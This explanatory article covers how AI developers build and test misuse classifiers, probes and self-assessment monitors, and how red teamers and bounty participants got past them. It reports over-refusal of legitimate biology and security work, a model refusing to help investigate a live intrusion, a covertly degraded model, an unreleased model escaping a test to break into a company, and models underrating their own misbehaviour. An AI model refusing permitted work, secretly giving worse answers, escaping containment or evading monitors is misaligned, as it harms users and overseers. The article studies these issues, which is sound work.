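Even with good coverage, the filter might not be useful. A filter that always returned "harmful or harmless" would have 100% coverage, and Leong didn't measure how often the recalibrated filters abstained. For now, the alarm is more useful than the automatic repair, because developers can use it to decide when to collect and label new examples.

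### What fresher user data would repair

Fresh data has worked best for long conversations. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that OpenAI used real conversations to find risks and retrained its model with help from clinicians. OpenAI also built a test of long conversations from real-world scenarios that were likely to cause failures, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. It estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. At that rate, a service with 100 million messages a day would receive 50,000 such messages daily, which is enough to learn from.

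Some of the remaining problems need more than new examples. OpenAI explains in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that a request can look harmless unless the model knows about a warning sign in an earlier chat. A model can't learn to use information it never receives, so OpenAI now has another model write short safety notes that carry over between chats. By contrast, logs probably contain many indirect signs of suicide risk, but those signs help only if someone recognises and labels them.

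New data would help most in languages where a product already has many users. A chatbot may have plenty of conversations in Hindi but few in Twi, and its developer may struggle to find people who can label the Twi ones. Translations can fill part of the gap but may miss how people phrase things.

Developers can fix some filter failures without user data. Pinneri and Louizos generated their rewordings automatically, and a developer could also attach documents to existing labelled prompts automatically. New data would matter more after a change like the one at PAN. Labelled examples of short, multilingual reasoning would probably have helped a great deal there, but such examples appear only once the new format is in use.

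New tools have the same problem, and developers' promises not to train on business data make it worse. In July 2026, OpenAI described a long-running agent that behaved in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI had released the agent only internally and was monitoring it, so the company could pause access, build new tests from the behavior it had seen, and strengthen the safeguards before restoring access. The fix used new data, but it also relied on a system outside the model to limit the damage in the meantime.

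A runtime filter for tool calls can be a fixed set of rules, which doesn't have to learn from past traffic. Cartagena and Teixeira found that blocking forbidden calls and removing personal details from the results reduced leaks in all six models. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, so the reduction came from the rules rather than a change in the models' behaviour.

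## How input and output filters work

Fixed rules suit tool calls because a developer can list the forbidden calls in advance. People can ask for a nerve agent in too many ways to list, so most text filters are classifiers trained on examples. The developer turns a written policy into training examples, and other software then acts on the trained classifier's scores.

### From a written policy to an action

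The policy defines what the filter should block and what it should allow. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes classifiers that learn one policy during training from general language models that read a policy in their prompt. A developer can change the policy in a prompt by editing the text, but the model has to process a long policy and write out a verdict for each exchange, which takes more compute than running a trained classifier.

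The most useful training examples lie near the boundary between harmful and harmless. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses a policy with 2,940 subcategories and pairs every harmful one with a harmless counterpart that has the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose. For example, a request for a convincing phishing email might be paired with a request from someone who trains staff to recognise such emails. A classifier that relied on the word "phishing" would treat both requests the same way and get one wrong.

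The classifier can be anything from a model with a few thousand parameters to a large language model, and a developer can run more than one at once. Anthropic runs several alongside each conversation, each checking for a specific kind of harm.

Stopping a response midway is more disruptive than refusing at the start, because the user has already begun reading. Switching the user to a weaker model is less disruptive than either, provided the company tells the user. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Claude Fable 5 at first silently gave worse answers to people who wanted help training advanced language models. After a backlash, Anthropic began openly switching them to Claude Opus 4.8.

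A filter can also let the response through and flag the conversation for someone to review. A false positive then takes up only the reviewer's time and doesn't interrupt the user. However, a dangerous answer still reaches the user. Review works best for misuse that takes many conversations, such as a fraud operation, because the company can close the account before most of the harm is done.

The action can fail even when the classifier works. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that switched off both blocking and logging. Because the classifier's alarms weren't recorded, Anthropic had to search the raw transcripts to find the flagged chats later. It used Claude Sonnet 5 for the search, which marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate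 red teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. If the company had logged alarms separately from blocking, it could have noticed the mistake much sooner.

### How Anthropic built its first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic generates training examples for its Constitutional Classifiers with a language model that hasn't been trained to be harmless, because a model that refused harmful requests couldn't write the harmful examples. Another model removes accidental refusals, which would otherwise be labelled as harmful text.

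Software then creates more examples by translating the existing ones, rewording them, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. An automated attacker adds others. To reduce false positives, Anthropic also includes ordinary harmless questions, which it collected from contractors rather than from customers' conversations.

Unlike real user inputs, these training examples start from what the developer wants to prevent, so they can include requests that no customer has ever made. They can also miss things customers do regularly, which may be why Anthropic later suggested that data more representative of production traffic could improve its classifiers.

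Both classifiers are language models, but the output classifier is harder to train because it has to score the response after every token, while each training example has only one label for the complete response.

Anthropic could train the score at every token to match the label. This is stable, but it doesn't quite fit how the filter works. Once the filter has stopped a response, a low score on a later token can't undo the decision, so the highest score so far is what counts. Training only on the highest score can be unstable, however, because a single token in each response then determines how the weights change. Anthropic therefore moves gradually from one method to the other:

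*p* = (1 − *ω*) × *s* + *ω* × *m*

Here *s* is the score at the current token, *m* is the highest score so far, and *ω* rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Suppose the scores for three tokens are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3. The value for the third token is 0.3 at the start of training and 0.7 by the end. That 0.7 is the second token's score, which would have stopped the response if the threshold were 0.6.

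### What the first generation achieved

Anthropic tested two versions, and their results are easy to confuse. The first, a prototype, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, with bounties of up to $15,000, and 183 actively took part. Anthropic reports over 3,000 hours of red teaming, based on a central estimate of 4,720 hours with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

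The testers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nine contained answers to more than six questions with at least half that detail. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unprotected model would give, no tester got more than six answers, even when all of that tester's attempts were combined.

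But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A filter that blocks that much will be hard to get past, so its resistance to attacks is weak evidence about any filter customers would accept.

Anthropic also replayed a sample of the testers' prompts with different safeguards. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and about 14% against a safety-trained one. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier too reduced it to 0.5%. Even the unprotected model's rate was low, probably because the testers had changed the questions so much to get past the filters that the answers were no longer very harmful. The small benefit from safety training may therefore be specific to these prompts.

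The second version covered chemical weapons and had more rules about harmless content, new thresholds and smaller classifiers. This version cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It also blocked over 95% of attacks that used methods absent from its training examples, which suggests that it had learned to recognize more than the jailbreaks it was trained on. It needed 23.7% more computing power than the model alone and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, though the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

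In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who passed at least one level together spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Four participants passed all eight levels, all in the last two days. One of them used a universal jailbreak. Another used a method that Anthropic considered borderline because it involved supplying parts of one answer. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

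The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to test a recipe in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them. Still, the filter lasted five days against a few hundred determined people, a short time for a safeguard against chemical weapons.

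### Reading the question and the response together

Testers later found attacks on the first generation in which the response looked harmless to anyone who hadn't read the request.

Some attacks that get past filters also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. An attacker who gets past the filters may therefore get instructions that don't work. Anthropic didn't want to rely on this, because the drop varied so much between attacks that attackers could probably find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

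The exchange classifier replaced the separate input and output classifiers. It checks the request first, then checks the response in small batches of tokens, with the request as context. Anthropic compared the two designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. One of the 2 attacks on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

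### A cheap check before an expensive one

Almost all traffic is harmless, so running the costly exchange classifier on every conversation wastes most of the effort. Anthropic's solution was a cascade, in which a cheap classifier reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better one. The average cost of checking an exchange is:

*C* = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the cheap and expensive classifiers, and *f* is the share of traffic that the cheap one passes on. In Anthropic's first cascade, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the expensive classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the total is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units. The cheap classifier accounts for about 77% of this, so making it cheaper is the best way to save more money.

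The first classifier can tolerate many false positives, because users notice them only if the second, stronger classifier agrees. The first classifier's false negatives are much more serious. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that if an attacker can make the first classifier rate a prompt as harmless with high confidence, the prompt will never reach the second.

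In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute screens every prompt and passes the ones it flags to a second classifier that uses more. In tests on a fixed set of prompts, a cascade sometimes did slightly better than the second classifier alone. The two classifiers made different mistakes, so the first cleared some harmless prompts that the second would have wrongly flagged. This advantage could disappear once attackers start looking for prompts that the first classifier misses.

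Testers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts against Anthropic's first cascade. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets the model to answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, though they needed automated tools and much effort. A bounty programme can therefore miss an attack that a better-equipped team would find.

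### Probes

For a cheaper first check, Anthropic turned to the calculations that the protected model was already making. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input instead of text. A linear probe, the simplest type, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total to a probability:

*z* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

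The *h* values are the activations for one token. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Suppose there are only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. Then *z* is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and *p* is about 0.82. A real probe does the same with many thousands of activations.

A probe takes very little computing power, because it uses activations that the model has to calculate anyway. Anthropic estimates that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

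A raw probe's score fluctuates from token to token, so one unusual token could stop a harmless response. Anthropic therefore trains the probe on the average of *z* over 16 tokens. If 15 tokens have a *z* of −4 and one has a *z* of 8, the average is −3.25, or a probability of about 4%.

Another problem is that the training labels apply to whole conversations. Two conversations can share the same harmless opening even if only one later turns harmful. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to give that opening a score of about 50%, because half of the conversations that began this way were labeled harmful. Anthropic instead gives each token a weight proportional to *e*^*z*, using the averaged *z*. A token with a *z* of 2 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a *z* of −4. Training therefore penalizes the probe very little for giving the opening a low score,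 but heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation.

On about 7,000 stored exchanges from human attackers, the probe did better than the low-compute classifier from the first cascade and nearly as well as the high-compute one. It let through about 1.4% of attacks when it used activations from every layer, and more when it used fewer layers. Combining the probe with the high-compute classifier worked better than using either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two text classifiers.

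The production system uses both. The probe checks every exchange and passes on about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The final score is then:

0.55 × *z* from the probe + 0.45 × *z* from the classifier

With a probe as the first check, *c*₁ is close to zero and the total compute is about 0.055 units, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. Anthropic reports this eightfold reduction and says the filter adds about 1% to the computing power that Claude Opus 4 uses.

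| Design | Computing cost (first row = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

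The clearest improvement is that the production system uses less computation. The evidence on robustness is weaker because testers had so few successes. If the production system were as vulnerable as the separate classifiers, testers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the protected model and the bounty rules between tests. However, testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system without finding a jailbreak that got at least half the usual detail on all eight questions.

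Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% reduction from the original 0.38%. The separate classifiers in the table had already achieved part of that reduction, with a refusal rate of 0.073%. The production system refused slightly more than the cascade before it but used about an eighth of the compute.

### Using a probe to monitor agents

Probes can also monitor an agent throughout a long task. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built one for Reflection AI's model Beam. Their probe updates a running summary of the conversation at every token, so earlier messages affect later scores. For training, they labelled each request, action or explanation separately. An agent may do an hour of ordinary work before it deletes somebody's records, and a single label for the whole session wouldn't identify where the harm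 began.

The probe learned from over a million labelled passages. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large general-purpose model that read the text. The comparison somewhat favoured the probe, which had learned from labels produced by the same procedure as the test labels, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt at each passage.

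Text classifiers did better than the probe in other tests. All three that Alfano and colleagues tried were more accurate on single requests about hacking when few false positives were allowed. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, while none of the text classifiers flagged more than 0.09%.

The researchers then replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. When they counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response, the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had never received feedback from the probe, so a real attacker who could learn from each block might do better.

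Running the probe also slowed Beam, even though it took very few calculations. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe on its own graphics processor, Beam produced text 0.6% more slowly. When the probe shared a processor with the model, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

Running a probe requires access to the model's activations. A company that uses a model through an API normally doesn't have this access, so it depends on the developer to run the probe. A probe is also trained on one model's activations, so a developer that releases a new model will usually have to train a new probe, but can keep using the same text classifier.

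### Asking the model to judge its own conversation

In October 2026, Anthropic described a method that uses the whole model as the classifier (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). The method adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking it to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then writes a brief assessment that includes whether the user may have asked for something harmful, the kind of harm, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation.

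Assessing a conversation that Claude has just processed takes only a short instruction and a few tokens of output, because the results of that processing are still in memory. A separate classifier of the same size would have to process the entire conversation first. Claude also tends to interpret the conversation better than a small classifier would, and the assessments should improve with each new model.

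On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier and exclude misuse that both systems missed, so self-assessment may catch less than 78% of all misuse. Zhang and colleagues report that since June self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't identified, and has helped the company improve its other classifiers.

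A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for blocking, because a service with 100 million harmless conversations a day would interrupt a million of them. The same rate is more tolerable for deciding what to review, especially since the assessment includes a priority score. But the assessment comes after the response, so by itself it can't prevent the first dangerous answer.

The other weakness of self-assessment is that a jailbreak that persuades Claude to help may also persuade it that the conversation was harmless. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, makes this objection and recommends keeping separate controls that the model can't override. A small classifier may understand less, but it hasn't taken part in the conversation that persuaded Claude.

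Models also seem to be poor judges of their own conduct. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), an outside judge rated 478 cases of self-reported misbehaviour as medium or high in severity. The models had rated 474 of them as low. Judging a user's request is a different task, and a model may be more candid about someone else's behaviour. Still, the result is a reason to check Claude's priority scores against a separate classifier, as Anthropic did.

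Even a perfect assessment of one conversation can miss a harmful task that someone has split across many conversations. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Anthropic's monitoring system for business customers looks for this kind of misuse.

### Open guard models

A company that runs an open-weight model, or wants its own check on another company's model, can download a guard model. Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard each come with a fixed list of harm categories. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Mistral's Shieldstral follow a policy the deployer writes, so a children's homework app and a crime-fiction site could use the same model with different rules.

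Guard models vary in how much of an exchange they read. HaloGuard reads only the user's prompt, so it can't catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. The original Llama Guard 3 scores individual messages. *TRACE* (2026), a study of attacks that build up over a conversation, had to adapt it by supplying the whole conversation and instructing it to consider where the requests were heading.

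Small guard models can be accurate. The smaller version of HaloGuard has 0.8 billion parameters, so it can run before every request with little computation. Averaged over seven public tests, it wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. A version five times as large wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless prompts. HaloGuard's developers think many of the apparent misses are labeling errors in the tests.

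Iris Content Guard, also from Reflection AI, reads requests and responses and gives a score for each of 14 kinds of harm. To build it, Ovalle and colleagues trained probes on every layer of a 32-layer language model and found that harm was easier to detect at layer 18 than at the last layer. They discarded the last 14 layers and trained the remaining 18 as a classifier. It runs on a single high-end graphics processor.

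The researchers compared Iris with seven other open models on their own test set, allowing each model to flag at most 5% of harmless items. Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses. The next best results were 66.1% for requests, from the general-purpose model Qwen3.8-27B, and 65.7% for responses, from Shieldstral.

With its ordinary verdicts, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another general-purpose model, had almost the same F1 score as Iris on requests, but it caught only 46.6% of harmful requests under the 5% limit. Models that reason before giving a verdict tend to produce scores near one extreme or the other, so a developer who raises the threshold to avoid false positives has few intermediate scores to choose from and also loses many correct detections.

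Iris had been trained on the policy behind the test, which gave it an advantage over models that were only given the policy to follow. On public tests, after the team had removed items whose labels conflicted with its policy, the best general-purpose models scored slightly higher than Iris but used much more computing power. Iris also caught fewer requests about chemical weapons than the best alternative (61.1% compared with 65.6%), a weakness that an average over 14 categories can hide, even though a miss in this category would do the most damage.

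*The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, which describes an older benchmark, reports disappointing results for the specialised products then on the market. The newer guard models are clearly better, but they have been tested far less than Anthropic's classifiers, which have been through thousands of hours of paid attacks. Anyone can also download the guard models, so an attacker can practise against them in private. Deployers can make up for some of these weaknesses by training the guard further on their own examples, which customers of a closed system usually can't do.

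Iris is intended for English conversations and doesn't yet cover agents that use tools. Ovalle and colleagues advise deployers to set thresholds using a labelled sample of their own conversations, because a setting that flagged 5% of harmless items in the test may flag a different share of their users' messages.

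## Where the threshold is set and who is wrongly blocked

Most of the people a filter blocks may have done nothing wrong, even if the filter is very accurate. Suppose 100 out of one million conversations are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 95 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones.

### Why most alarms are false

Precision, the share of alarms that are right, depends on how common harm is as well as on the filter:

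precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Here *π* is the base rate (the share of all conversations that are harmful), *r* is the share of harmful conversations the filter catches, and *f* is the share of harmless ones it flags. In the example, precision is 8.7%. The same filter would have a precision of 91% if one conversation in 100 were harmful, and 99.9% on a test set in which half the examples are harmful. Precision on such a test set is therefore a poor guide to how often alarms will be right in live use.

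A single alarm is therefore weak evidence against a user. A company that closed every flagged account would close about ten innocent ones for each guilty one. Staff could check the alarms first, but at five minutes each, the alarms from one million conversations would take about 91 hours. A second classifier is faster. If it confirms 95% of the correct alarms and 5% of the false ones, about 90 correct alarms and 50 false ones remain, and precision rises to 64%, but about five more harmful conversations are missed.

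Suppose the developer lowers the first filter's threshold until it catches 99% of harmful conversations but flags 1% of harmless ones. The filter then stops four more harmful conversations and blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones, or about 2,250 for each additional harmful one stopped. That would be far too many if the harmful conversations involved insults, but it might be justified if they involved nerve agents.

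One way to decide is to compare expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the cost of missing a harmful request and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking makes sense when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

If *H* is 10,000 times *B*, the developer should block any request with more than about a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful. In the example, that is the average chance across all conversations, so the filter should allow a request only if it looks safer than average. Nobody can reliably estimate *H* for a biological weapon, but the rule shows how a developer could reasonably block requests that are almost certainly harmless. A fallback helps because if a weaker model can still give the user a decent answer, *B* is smaller and the developer can reasonably block more.

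False alarms also fall unevenly, so a low overall rate can hide a high rate on one topic. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless conversations, and all of those false alarms come from the 1% that are about biology, it blocks 10% of harmless biology conversations, while users discussing other topics see no problem.

### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using Claude's answers to train a competing model). In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that Claude Opus 4.8 answered when they did. It warned that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests, but didn't estimate how many.

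At a 5% fallback rate, one million sessions would include 50,000 fallbacks. If 100 of the million sessions were harmful, at least 99.8% of the fallbacks would affect harmless sessions. Anthropic wouldn't count all of these as mistakes, because it also wanted to block dual-use requests.

Anthropic also blocked requests that it thought were probably harmless but had a small chance of being harmful. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests a "safety margin". In cybersecurity, the margin is added to the requests the classifiers are meant to block, which include clearly dangerous ones, such as a request for a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security flaws. A wider margin means fewer missed attacks. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier will reach only the harmless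 material in the margin. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The biology filter was broader still. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough, because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and its models had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Models of Fable 5's class did better than specialised protein models, without specific training for the task. The virus was a harmless type that doctors use to deliver gene therapy, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous one. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months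 while it refined the filter.

Some of the resulting blocks were absurd. The day after the launch, Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got a downgrade, though the question worked normally soon afterwards. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many academic subjects. It still scored 53%, the highest recorded at the time, but its ranking fell considerably in comparisons that counted refusals as failures.

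After outside researchers found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards in June, Anthropic widened the margin again, though it later shrank. The company trained a stricter classifier and acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Anthropic designed a safeguard to silently worsen Fable 5's help with training advanced language models, but didn't mention it in the launch announcement. The model's system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, lists the affected work, including designing AI chips and building the systems that train a model across many machines. Anthropic worried about speeding up developers whose models would be as risky as its own but have weaker safeguards. It planned to weaken the answers by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal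 activity or fine-tuning a small part of the model.

In the Interconnects article, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use its visible filters, even though they were frustrating. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned AI", and thought the policy looked more like a way to protect Anthropic's competitive position than a safety measure. Other critics worried about academics who test models or do AI research in the public interest. If Fable 5 did badly in an experiment, these researchers couldn't know whether the model or the safeguard was responsible.

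A hidden false positive is also harder to correct. A user who sees a fallback can rephrase the question, try another model or complain, but a user who is given a worse answer without being told may rely on it, and Anthropic would be unlikely to find out about the error.

Late on June 10, one day after the launch, Anthropic changed the policy and said it would openly send these requests to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's apology to WIRED, which included the words "We made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, whereas it could release a hidden one quickly and target it more narrowly, with very few false positives. This reasoning is coherent, but the approach reduced the number of people affected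 by hiding the safeguard from them. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Lambert praised the quick response but thought it didn't fully restore trust.

### What the later revisions changed

In August, Anthropic announced an 85% fall in biology fallbacks, which would turn 1,000 fallbacks into about 150. Raising the threshold could have achieved this, but it would have lowered *r* as well as *f*. Anthropic instead retrained the classifier on a policy that describes harmless uses in detail, which can lower *f* without lowering *r*. Anthropic hasn't published *r* for either version, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came without a loss of protection.

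In August, the 85% figure described all biology-related fallbacks, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic admitted that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

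Better training data may not prevent wrongful blocks when legitimate and harmful requests look alike. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A poisoner might ask for help with the same step, and a classifier would have little in the text to tell the two requests apart.

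For cybersecurity, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's filters interrupt users of Claude Code, its programming tool, about 60% less often per session. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, though it still may not write code to exploit them. In June, Anthropic meant to block requests to find vulnerabilities, but by September it was counting those blocks among the false positives it had removed. A false positive rate therefore depends on what the developer chooses to block as well as on how accurately the classifier applies that policy.

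These changes haven't ended the blocks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which describes the current model, says many cybersecurity and biology queries still go to less capable models.

### Complaints from professionals

Security staff often have to study the same malware and exploits that attackers use. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), an article for the security research group Cisco Talos, describes a case from July, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud-based model to help investigate, but the model refused, and the company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Bianco points out that most organisations don't have the expertise to switch models during an attack.

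Bianco argues that attackers avoid this penalty because they can choose a model with few restrictions. If an open-weight model can do the same job as the restricted one, the filter mainly slows down defenders, but it still denies attackers something valuable if the restricted model is much better at hacking. Bianco thinks open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, whereas Anthropic thought Fable 5's underlying model was far enough ahead that criminals would work hard to get past its safeguards.

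Biologists have a similar complaint about automated research. A protein design program may use a language model for many successive steps, and Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) point out in *RefusalBench* that a refusal at any step stops the whole process. They cite an earlier study in which three of six leading models refused every protein design task. Falling back to a weaker model may not help if that model also refuses. In their own tests from May, Claude Opus 4.7, the version before Fable 5's initial fallback, refused most of the harmless biology requests.

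### Refusals that come from training

Safety training also teaches models to refuse some harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. Early tests used questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six current models 5,914 harmless prompts, most of them from over-refusal tests, and logged blocks by the providers' classifiers separately. The models scored close to the maximum on the classic test sets, so those sets no longer reveal much difference between models.

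Wrongful refusals are harder to avoid in specialist work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, March 2026) analyzes 2,390 requests from a US competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. These figures count vague answers that avoided useful details as refusals. Llama is an open-weight model, so its refusals probably came from training.

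The models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems more secure and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words like "exploit" and 11.2% of the others. Campbell and colleagues found that the overall meaning of a request predicted refusals much better than its security terms and claims of authorisation did (0.827 compared with 0.572, on a scale where 0.5 is chance), so the models weren't simply matching words. These models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current products, but the language of attack and defence still overlaps.

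*RefusalBench* provides more recent figures for biology. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three protein research requests. Each set used the same task with three different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and either a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated germs. They gave each request to each of 19 models five times. Youden's *J*, one measure of how well a model distinguishes the cases, is the refusal rate for the most dangerous targets minus the rate for harmless ones.

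| Model | Refused, harmless target | Refused, most dangerous target | Youden's *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.01 |

Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the refusal rate for harmless targets more than doubled, while the rate for the most dangerous targets was already 100%. Mistral Large 3 almost never refused legitimate biologists, but it also refused only one of 75 attempts at requests written to be plainly harmful. *J* is an imperfect measure of safety because even the requests about the most dangerous targets described legitimate research, so a model that answered them may have been right to help.

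These figures don't separate the effects of training from those of filters. Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models came with the same kind of reason, which Weidener and colleagues interpret as a sign of a fixed filter rather than a model judging each case. They therefore attribute the results to Anthropic's whole service. Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model, so its very high refusal rate is probably due more to training, although the company hosting it could have added a filter.

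The source of a refusal matters less to the user than what happens next. If a filter caused it, another model may answer instead, but if the main model refused, the user usually gets no second answer.

### Verified access for professionals

The students in the security competition had permission to do everything they asked about, but the models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned this authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. When Campbell and colleagues removed the claim from the requests that included it and reran them, refusals fell to 13.7%. Attackers often claim to be authorised too, and a model can't check whether the claim is true.

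However, a developer can check. Verification also separates a group of users with a lower base rate of misuse. If only one in a million of their conversations is harmful, 99.9% of the alarms they trigger in the filter from the opening example would be false, which is a good reason to give them a higher threshold.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels for paying customers. Defense Access covers work such as investigating attacks and analysing malware. An individual applicant must show government-issued photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must provide its registration details, use multi-factor authentication and replace its access keys at least every seven days. Red Team Access, for companies that carry out authorised attacks, also requires background checks, organisation-controlled devices and evidence of professional experience. Specialized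 Access covers tests of systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications for it with the US government.

The security requirements make sense because a verified account is worth stealing. Anthropic also normally requires participants to let it retain their data, which helps it notice misuse after approval.

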